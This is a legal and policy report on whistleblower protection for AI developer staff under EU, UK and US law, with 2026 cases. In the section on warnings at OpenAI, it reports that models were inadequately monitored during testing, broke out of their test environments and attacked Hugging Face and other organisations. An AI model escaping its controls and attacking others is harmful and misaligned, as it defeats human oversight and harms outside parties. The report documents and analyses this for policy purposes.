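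A whistleblower who meets the Directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret, provided she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach she reported. This protection is broader than the American immunity for trade secrets, which covers neither contract claims nor disclosures to the press. She can still face prosecution if she got the information by committing a crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account. An employment contract cannot waive her rights or force her into arbitration.

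The Directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Suppose an engineer reports a breach in March and her company refuses her a promotion in September. Under the American contributing-factor test, she would have to show that the report contributed to the refusal, which the six-month gap would make difficult. Under the Directive, she has to prove only that she made the report and lost the promotion. The company must then prove that it refused her the promotion on duly justified grounds.

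An employer might object that a weak employee could protect herself by reporting something just before her annual review. The employer can answer her claim with records of poor work from before the report, which a well-run company should have.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The Directive covers the EU laws listed in its annex, which does not include the AI Act. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of AI Act infringements. The Commission confirmed in November 2025 that protection from retaliation for these reports would start on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025).

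The EU amended the AI Act just before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 87 unchanged, so the protection began on schedule.

However, the Omnibus postponed many of the duties whose breach an employee might want to report. The main requirements for high-risk AI systems now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Suppose an engineer discovers in December 2026 that her company trained its recruitment software on badly biased data. She cannot yet report a breach of the AI Act's rules on training data, because those rules do not bind the company until December 2027. She might still be able to report a breach of EU data protection law,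 which the Directive already covers.

The delay matters less to staff who work on the largest models. The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. But for models already on the market by August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

Staff may also have had some protection before August 2026. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argues in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that EU whistleblowing rules on product safety may already cover certain AI concerns. The Directive has also covered EU rules on unfair commercial practices from the start, and a developer may be breaking those rules if it tells European consumers that its chatbot passed a safety test it failed.

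National law could still cause difficulties. A dismissed engineer in Munich, for example, would sue under Germany's whistleblower law rather than the Directive. If a national law lists the EU acts it covers and omits the AI Act, an employer could argue that it does not protect the employee. The employee would have a strong answer in Article 87, but a court might have to decide.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

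The EU AI Office launched its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises, can submit reports and documents in any EU language. They can stay anonymous and use a secure inbox to follow their report's progress and answer questions. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the tool's intended users.

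According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, other people can use a separate complaints tool, but they have to identify themselves. A user who discovers that a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon would use this tool, while a tester who found the same thing while working for the developer could use the anonymous tool.

A report to the AI Office gives the same protection from retaliation as a report to a national authority. It is less clear whether the whistleblower could go public if the Office failed to act, because the Directive's deadlines run from reports to national authorities and the AI Office is an EU body. A whistleblower who might later speak to the press would therefore be safer also reporting to a national authority.

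The tool offers less to people who work outside Europe. The safety engineer in the five-insider case could send the test records to the AI Office from California. But the Directive is unlikely to protect her job, because the working relationship must come under EU law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. California's section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of American law, so it probably would not cover a report that her employer had broken the AI Act. Her main protection would be anonymity, but the company could identify her if only a few people had access to the records.

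### A danger that breaches no EU rule

The Directive protects reports of "breaches", so in the EU, as in California, someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule may not be protected. If an engineer in Europe believes that her company's new model could help someone poison a city's water supply, her protection for reporting it depends partly on how large the model is.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. Article 55 requires providers of such models to assess and mitigate the risk. An engineer who thinks the safeguards are inadequate can therefore often report the danger as a suspected breach of Article 55. Unlike a covered employee in California, she does not have to show that a single incident could hurt more than 50 people. At least for the largest models, a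 danger is much more likely to involve a breach of the law in the EU than in California.

If the model is smaller, she can try the second half of the Directive's definition, which covers lawful conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of EU rules. A good example would be a company that split one training run into two on paper to keep each below 10^25 operations. She could also argue that a dangerous release defeats the AI Act's general purpose of protecting health and safety. But on that reading almost any dangerous AI product would count as a breach, and a court would probably want her to identify a specific rule that the company had evaded.

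Concerns about a model that the company has not released are even harder to report, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, as the text in ETO AGORA shows. The Directive covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so an engineer can report an unsafe model shortly before its release. If the company plans to use the model only for its own research, there may be no future breach to report, even if she fears that the model will escape its controls.

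National law can fill the gap, because member states may go beyond the Directive. Ireland, where several large American technology companies have their European headquarters, protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger. France protects reports of a threat to the general interest. An engineer in Dublin or Paris could therefore have protection that a colleague in another member state lacks.

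EU authorities can themselves act on some dangers even when no law has been broken. The amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk even if it suspects no infringement. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. National authorities have a similar power over high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

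The reporting tool also accepts warnings about dangers that break no law. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, says that the AI Office can assess a concern and give feedback whether or not anyone has broken the law. The EU therefore invites such reports and can act on them, but the Directive does not clearly protect the people who make them. The EU could solve this by extending Article 87 to any report that could justify an evaluation of systemic risk.

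### What an AI Office official must report

The Directive binds member states, and does not govern how the Commission treats its own staff. AI Office officials come under the EU's Staff Regulations instead. Under Article 22a, quoted in Renouveau & Démocratie's *Whistleblower protection*, officials must report two kinds of wrongdoing that they discover in connection with their duties:

- possible illegal activity, including fraud or corruption, that is "detrimental to the interests of the Union";
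- conduct at work that may be a serious failure by officials to meet their obligations.

An EU official must report in writing and without delay to her immediate superior, her director-general, the secretary-general or the European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF). She can face disciplinary action for failing to report, but her institution may not penalise her for reporting reasonably and honestly.

Article 22b of the EU Staff Regulations lets an official take a concern about wrongdoing to the president of the Commission, the Council, the Parliament or the Court of Auditors, or to the European Ombudsman. She must honestly and reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. She must also have reported it first to the EU's anti-fraud office (OLAF) or her own institution, and given that body the period it set for acting on the report. The body must tell her within 60 days what that period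 is. If it sets six months and a dangerous model is due for release in two weeks, she has a good argument that the period is unreasonable and that she need not wait.

Article 22c requires each institution to adopt rules for handling whistleblowers' complaints about their treatment. The European Parliament's *Internal Rules Implementing Article 22c of the Staff Regulations* (2024) also rely on the conditions of employment for temporary and contract staff. Many of the AI Office's technical specialists have such contracts, so it matters that the same rules cover them.

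The Commission was revising its internal rules in 2026. *The draft revision of the whistleblowing internal rules falls drastically short* (2026), by the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie, argued that no staff member could credibly claim the Commission's own services meaningfully applied the Directive's standards. The union has an interest in stronger rules and relies partly on its experience of helping colleagues, but it makes a good point about the imbalance in Article 22a. An institution that punishes staff for failing to report ought to protect them at least as well as the Directive requires companies to protect their staff.

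In the five-insider case, the AI Office official probably has no duty under Article 22a to report a fraud on an American agency, because the loss does not harm the Union's interests. If the developer had given the AI Office the same false assurance, it would have obstructed the Union's own supervision, and the duty would probably apply. The official could fulfil that duty by writing to her head of unit. The Commission could then demand the test records from the developer and fine the company if it supplied misleading information.

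Article 22a does not cover danger by itself. If a developer honestly tells an AI Office official that its model can help users make a pathogen, she has found neither illegal activity nor misconduct by an official. She would still report the result as part of her job, but Article 22a would not protect her from a manager who resented the report. If her director ordered her to delete the finding to please the developer, that order could be a serious failure to meet his obligations, and she would have to report the order.

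### What the official may not reveal

Article 17 of the Staff Regulations forbids officials to disclose, without authorisation, information they receive at work, unless it is already public. The ban continues after they leave. Neither Article 22a nor Article 22b names journalists, individual members of the European Parliament or foreign governments as recipients. The official would therefore risk disciplinary action if she sent the test records to the American agency's inspector general, even if her evidence was accurate.

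Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the developer's information, including trade secrets and source code. The Commission as an institution, rather than its individual staff, can share confidential information with regulators in countries with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. An agency that only bought the model may not count as a regulator.

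For trade secrets, Article 78 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, which include disclosures that reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. An official who gave a newspaper evidence of a deception could therefore argue that she had not broken Article 78. That argument would not help her under Article 17, which has no similar exception, and it would not give her the protection of Article 22b.

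The AI Office official's remaining defence would be freedom of expression. In *Connolly v Commission* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the dismissal of an official who had published a book without permission, though the book attacked plans for the single currency rather than exposing wrongdoing. In *Guja v Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a press officer in a prosecutor's office who had given a newspaper letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. The court considered whether he had another effective channel, how important and authentic the information was, how much harm the disclosure did, what motivated him, and how severe the penalty was. An AI Office official who had not yet tried OLAF or the Ombudsman would struggle to show that she had no other effective channel.

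### What British law protects

British protection comes from Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament added through the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*. Under section 43B, a worker makes a "qualifying disclosure" if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show at least one of the following:

- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
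- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The FCA Handbook, the rulebook of Britain's financial regulator, lists danger to health and safety as a separate ground for a *protected disclosure*. An engineer can therefore report a model that endangers just one person, even if her company has broken no law.

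The failure or danger can be past, present or likely. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an employment appeal tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. Someone who fears an improbable catastrophe may still meet this test, because the section requires only that people are likely to be in danger, even if they are unlikely to be hurt. A model with a 1% chance of helping to cause a mass poisoning arguably puts people in danger as soon as the company releases it.

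The Act protects "workers", including employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally. It generally excludes people who run their own business and treat the developer as a client. A specialist who tests models for five companies would therefore have less protection in Britain than in France. Testing firms also cannot bring their own claims in Britain, as they can in the EU.

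A guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) confirms that workers do not need to act in good faith to be protected. An engineer who reports a real danger partly to embarrass a manager she dislikes still has protection, but a tribunal can reduce her compensation by up to 25% if it finds that she acted in bad faith.

### Manager, regulator and press

The conditions for protection become stricter the further outside the employer a worker reports. A worker who reports to her employer need only make a qualifying disclosure to be protected. If she reports to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list, she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that person's remit and that her information is substantially true.

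To disclose something to the press or anyone else, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be seeking personal gain. The disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. She must also satisfy one of these conditions:

- she reasonably expects retaliation if she tells her employer or a prescribed person;
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably fears that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence;
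- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person.

If the wrongdoing or danger is exceptionally serious, she does not have to meet any of these three conditions. A model that is about to give terrorists a usable weapon design would probably qualify, but a misleading score in a marketing brochure would not.

No prescribed person appears to have a general remit over AI safety, but some have powers that overlap with it. *Amendments to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* gave the communications regulator Ofcom a remit over services that the Online Safety Act regulates, which could include some chatbots. The Information Commissioner covers data protection. The Health and Safety Executive covers risks to the public from work activities. An engineer could argue that this remit includes building a dangerous model, though the Executive has little experience of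 AI models.

The gap affects warnings to UK AISI. Suppose a red-teamer at a London company believes that a lawful model could help someone make a nerve agent. UK AISI is the obvious body to tell, but it does not appear to be a prescribed person, so to be protected she would have to meet the same conditions as if she had called a journalist. A tribunal would be much more willing to accept that a confidential report to a government testing body was reasonable than a disclosure to the press. The government could remove the doubt about her protection by adding UK AISI to the list of prescribed persons.

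Section 43J voids any agreement to the extent that it stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. A developer therefore cannot use a non-disclosure agreement to stop her from telling her manager or a suitable regulator about a danger. The agreement still binds her if she gives the same information to a newspaper without meeting the stricter conditions.

A worker who suffers retaliation can take her case to an employment tribunal, and compensation has no upper limit. If she is dismissed, she has to show that the disclosure was the main reason, at least if she has not worked there long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. This test is harder to meet than the American contributing-factor test and much harder than the Directive's. She can ask the tribunal for interim relief, which may continue her salary until the hearing, but she must apply within seven days after the dismissal.

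### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The recent British reforms did little for AI staff. From April 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the types of wrongdoing listed in section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996. It also provides for the usual time limit for tribunal claims to rise from three months to six, which would give whistleblowers more time to find a lawyer.

The government has also revised the list of prescribed persons twice. A 2025 order added bodies that can receive reports about sanctions, including the Treasury, according to AAT Comment's *Whistleblowing related to sanctions*. Ministers made another order on 28 April, according to the UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026). Neither order appears to have given any body a general remit over AI.

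### The evaluator at UK AISI

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its permanent staff are civil servants. The whistleblowing provisions of the Employment Rights Act cover them, but not staff of the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. A GCHQ employee working on the same cyberattack test as a UK AISI evaluator could therefore lack the protection the evaluator has.

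The Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. It also forbids them to mislead ministers or Parliament, or to ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. A civil servant who sees a colleague break the Code should report it to a line manager or a nominated officer, and can also complain to the Civil Service Commission, an independent body. Under the Code, civil servants should also report evidence of crime to the police or another appropriate authority.

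If the evaluator's director ordered her to tell ministers that a model had failed 3 runs when it had failed 30, she could complain about a breach of the Code without proving that the false number endangered anyone. If the director only delayed publication, she would need evidence that the delay would mislead somebody.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some disclosures a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. For a civil servant outside the intelligence services, the offences mainly cover damaging disclosures about security, defence or international relations, and disclosures of information that could help someone commit a crime. The Act has no public interest defence. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords refused to allow one for David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper. It refused partly because he could have taken his concerns to officials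 or asked for permission to publish.

Under section 43B of the Employment Rights Act, a disclosure does not qualify for protection if the person commits an offence by making it. An evaluator whose disclosure breaches the Official Secrets Act therefore also loses her protection from dismissal. Section 43B does not require a conviction, so a tribunal might have to decide for itself whether she committed an offence.

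How these rules apply depends on what she reveals. A bare statement that a commercial model failed 30 of 100 runs probably does not fall within the Official Secrets Act, although disclosing it could still breach the Code and lead to her dismissal. The Act is more likely to cover the prompts that defeated the safeguards, because publishing them could help someone carry out an attack. Disclosing test results that UK AISI received in confidence from CAISSI would also be risky, since the Act covers confidential information from other governments and its confidentiality can be enough to show damage.

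In the five-insider case, the evaluator can safely tell her managers that the developer may have deceived an American agency. Section 43B covers wrongdoing in other countries and under foreign law, and an authorised report inside the department is not an offence. Her managers could then pass the warning to their American counterparts.

Going to the US Justice Department herself would be much riskier, especially if she wanted to bring a qui tam suit. The British conditions for disclosures to other recipients exclude disclosures for personal gain. Tribunals must ignore rewards that an "enactment" provides for, but that word probably refers to British legislation, not the American False Claims Act. She might therefore have a valid suit in the United States but no protection from dismissal in Britain.

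### Three public evaluators compared

| | CAISSI evaluator | UK AISI evaluator | AI Office official |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must or should report | Must disclose waste, fraud, abuse and corruption | Should report breaches of the Code and evidence of crime | Must report illegal activity that harms the Union, and serious misconduct by officials |
| Does her whistleblower law protect reports of danger where nobody broke a rule? | Yes | Yes | No |
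| Main protected recipients outside her own agency | Special Counsel and Congress | Prescribed persons, for matters within their remit | OLAF, then the Ombudsman and the presidents of the main EU institutions |
| Can the law protect a disclosure to the press? | Yes, unless a statute specifically prohibits it or an executive order requires secrecy | Yes, under strict conditions and only if it is not a crime | Not under the Staff Regulations |

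Suppose staff at CAISI, the UK AISI and the EU AI Office each find that a lawful model could help someone make a pathogen, and their managers decide to do nothing. The CAISI evaluator is protected from retaliation if she takes the finding to a member of Congress. The UK AISI evaluator might be protected if she takes it to the Health and Safety Executive, provided a tribunal accepts that the danger was within the Executive's remit. The AI Office official is protected in taking it outside the Commission only if she can show that her managers' inaction was serious misconduct.

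## How reporting channels and protections work in practice

Employees expose more large corporate frauds than auditors or the SEC do, and many say they suffered for it. That evidence comes mostly from finance and health care. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI developers, but a few events in 2026 give some idea of what happens when AI staff speak up.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions and excluded, among others, those against small or foreign companies, those that were dismissed and those that settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud.

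Employees had exposed the wrongdoing in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%. Journalists and regulators outside finance each accounted for 13%. The figure for employees is far below the 40% that Ganz and Koch give for whistleblowers, perhaps partly because the 17% counts only cases that employees first brought to light. The Enron case, for example, is attributed to *The Wall Street Journal*'s Texas edition, not to Sherron Watkins, the insider whom the press called the whistleblower. The count could also miss employees who secretly tipped off a journalist.

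The study's most important finding for lawmakers is that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in all other industries. In health care, the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often bring qui tam suits. Successful qui tam whistleblowers in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. The gap between health care and other industries remained after the researchers controlled for industry differences, so it is good evidence that money encourages people to report. But health care may differ in ways that are hard to control for, such as how easily a nurse can compare a bill with the treatment a patient received.

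Employees exposed about 37 (17%) of the 216 fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied. In 45% of those 37 cases, the employee stayed anonymous. Of the employees who were named, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. That figure probably describes only about 20 people, and it relies on their own accounts. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect, but their data end only about two years after Congress passed it. They also could not count frauds that nobody discovered, or employees who knew and kept quiet.

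### Internal hotlines

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them. Stubben and Welch had considered the opposite result possible, since many reports might simply mean that a company has many problems.

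The most likely explanation is that managers fixed some problems before they became expensive. But a company whose staff trust its managers may both receive more reports and behave better, so the hotline may not be the cause. The data came from a single hotline provider, NAVEX, and the researchers could not read what people had written.

NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) counts 2.15 million reports in 2024 from organisations with nearly 70 million employees, or about 3 for every 100 employees. About 55% concerned human resources, including harassment and discrimination, while 8% concerned workplace safety and 0.7% accounting, so most had nothing to do with public danger. An AI developer with 5,000 staff and the same reporting rate would receive about 150 reports a year, perhaps 80 of them about human resources. Directors who see only the total could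 easily miss two reports about a dangerous model.

### What official figures show

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits under the False Claims Act in the 2025 fiscal year. The Justice Department reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the act for that year, also a record. That total overstates what the government has collected, because it includes judgments that companies are appealing. More than $5.7 billion of it, or about 84%, came from health care cases.

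Retaliation complaints have a much weaker record. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6% of cases at the Labor Department's first stage and 6.5% of appeals to its judges. Those figures are old, but the department still settles far more complaints than it upholds. At the Merit Systems Protection Board, many whistleblower cases also end in a settlement or a dismissal on jurisdiction before a judge decides whether anyone retaliated.

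Employers have good reason to settle the strongest cases, which then do not count as wins, and some people complain because they expect to lose their jobs anyway. A low win rate therefore does not show that most complainants deserved to win. Still, an engineer deciding whether to speak up will probably see the low rate but not the terms of confidential settlements.

### Why AI may be different

The evidence from health care may not carry over to AI, mainly because danger is harder to prove than fraud. A false medical bill has a date, an amount and a patient. But an engineer who correctly warns that a model could help someone attack a power grid may never be proved right, for example if the company adds safeguards because of her warning and no attack happens.

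The rewards are different too, because an engineer who warns of a danger usually has no qui tam suit to bring. She may also own equity in the developer that would lose value if her warning delayed a product. But skilled AI researchers can find new jobs more easily than most hospital staff, so retaliation may frighten them less. Having other job options could also make them more likely to resign than to report, which leaves the company with fewer people who object.

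Stubben and Welch's study probably applies better, at least to ordinary misconduct such as falsified records. It provides little evidence on whether managers will listen to a warning that would delay their most important product.

### What developers promise

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. It also has an anonymous hotline. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared seven developers in the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative campaigned that year for other developers to publish theirs.

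Anthropic committed to an internal reporting process in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Under the version in force in mid-2025, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer had to update the board on substantial cases and overall trends, and reports about the officer's conduct could go to the board. The process was for breaches of the policy, so a danger the policy had not anticipated might not have qualified. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

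In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. That helps people who have left, but doesn't give them a way to get the company to investigate. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI said employees had whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. It gave much less detail about how xAI itself would handle a report.

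Google and Meta must have procedures for complaints about accounting because they are listed companies. Sarbanes-Oxley makes the board's audit committee responsible for those complaints and lets employees make them anonymously, but it does not require the committee to handle reports that a model is dangerous.

The channel SB 53 requires fills some of these gaps, because directors of a large frontier developer must see the reports. But the developer need not open it to contractors or former staff, and the law does not specify who investigates. LawAI warns that staff may not trust a channel run by an executive they might need to report, or by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company. To address this, a developer could have an outside firm receive the reports and send those about executives straight to independent directors. It could also let contractors use the channel at little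 extra cost.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the workers, the company added no security measures. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

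Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He did not dispute the emails in his reported comments.

The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees gave a warning. It is less certain that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The newspaper relied on the employees for the claim that nothing changed, and it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it may have seemed at the time, since executives at a large developer may receive many warnings that turn out to be wrong and that nobody reports on.

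Even so, the executives' answer is hard to defend. The employees had asked for more monitoring, which would have cost far less than stopping the tests. Having a release date doesn't show that monitoring is adequate, and it is a reason to add staff to the monitoring team.

SB 53 might have protected the employees' emails if they reasonably believed the emails revealed a catastrophic risk or showed that the company was breaking its own safety framework. But an email to an executive may not trigger the monthly updates and reports to directors required for warnings sent through the anonymous channel. An engineer who emails her manager would therefore be wise to submit the same warning through the channel, even if this makes it easier to guess who she is.

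Outsiders also had trouble reporting security flaws to OpenAI. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, said that his team's report of a serious flaw in ChatGPT languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly. The New York Times reports that OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the group $500. A reporting channel that depends on having friends at the company will not work for most people who need it.

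### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he also said executives privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

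His resignation was not a protected disclosure in the usual legal sense. He spoke to the public rather than to an agency or a manager, and his general warning did not identify a broken law or a particular dangerous model. There is also no sign that Anthropic retaliated against him. He could speak freely as long as he revealed nothing confidential and had not signed an agreement forbidding criticism.

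Suppose he had instead held a memo in which executives agreed to hide a failed safety test from investors. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. He could have sent the memo to the SEC, which could have demanded more documents and might eventually have paid him an award. Far fewer people would have heard about it, at least at first, but the agency would have had something specific to investigate.

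A public warning can still achieve things that a confidential report cannot. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Four days after the posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, although Coxon may not have influenced him.

Colleagues who agreed with Coxon took a greater legal risk because they still worked at Anthropic. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. He replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Whistleblower law would probably not have protected that reply. California forbids employers to control their staff's political activity. This rule might protect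 an employee who calls for a ban on new models, but it is less likely to protect one who only criticises the company's plans.

### New York's portal

On 17 September, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct by developers (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can report confidentially through her office's whistleblower portal. In a statement quoted in Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*, she invited information about AI technologies "that are violating the law", so it is unclear how much her office wants to hear about dangers that break no law.

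Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an engineer there who reports either a violation or a danger that breaks no law. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code probably protects an engineer who reports a violation to New York Attorney General Letitia James. But if the danger breaks no law, the California engineer would be safer reporting it to California's Attorney General, because SB 53 does not name other states' attorneys general as recipients.

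Mondaq lists the laws that James could use, including New York's data security law and the federal law against hacking. From 1 January 2027, James can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report incidents. So an employee who learns in February 2027 that her company hid an incident that month will have a clear violation to report.

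Open portals also attract useless submissions. In October 2025 James's office launched a different portal for information about federal immigration officers. Most of the submissions in one month were irrelevant, and many contained racial slurs, according to Straight Arrow's *NY AG Letitia James gets hundreds of taunts, racial slurs*. Her staff could sort AI reports faster by asking for a job title, a model name and supporting records, but these details could identify the sender if the report leaked.

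### What a recipient can do

Whoever receives a report needs enough technical skill to understand it and enough legal power to act on it. A duty to reply also helps, because an engineer who hears nothing cannot tell whether the agency is investigating her report or has ignored it.

| Recipient | Technical skill | Power to act | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's SB 53 channel | High | Can fix or withdraw the model | Monthly updates |
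| California's Attorney General | Needs specialists, according to LawAI | Can sue over violations | None in SB 53 |
| New York's Attorney General | Still building a specialist unit | Can demand evidence and sue over violations | None in the RAISE Act |
| CAISSI | High | Cannot order a developer to act | None specific to whistleblowers |
| EU AI Office | Employs technical specialists | Can demand documents, test models and seek fines | Accepts follow-up through a secure inbox, but the Directive's deadlines apply to national authorities |

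The developer knows the most and can act fastest, but also has the strongest reason to do nothing. CAISI can test whether an engineer's warning is right but cannot make the developer respond. In the United States, the skill to judge a danger and the power to stop it are therefore mostly held by different organizations.

On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will enforce AI safety laws and give technical help to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Ten days later, her office was still hiring attorneys for it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit will also need people who have tested models, because lawyers alone will not be able to tell whether 30 failures in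 100 test runs indicate a serious weakness.

State attorneys general can already demand documents and compel testimony before they sue, as Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains, and can use consumer protection laws that do not mention AI. They can also ask for more than a fine. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

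California law directs the Attorney General to refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. This works for a call about a false safety statement, but it is unclear which authority should receive a warning about a danger that breaks no law. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state recommended new laws on continuing oversight of developers and on emergencies. Legislators could use those laws to give one agency both the specialists and the power to act on such a warning.

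### What nobody outside can see

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but no report or retaliation claim under its whistleblower provisions appears to be public. Developers do not have to publish how many reports they receive through their anonymous channels. It is also not public whether the OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring used the company's anonymous channel, or whether directors saw their concerns.

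The lack of public cases could mean that few people have reported anything, that companies have resolved the reports they received, that staff do not trust the law, or that cases are confidential or have been settled privately. The Attorney General's first annual report, due in 2027, should give some information about the disclosures that office has received, but only in aggregate, so it may not show whether a warning led anyone to change a model. It will also leave out reports that stayed inside the companies, which are probably the majority.
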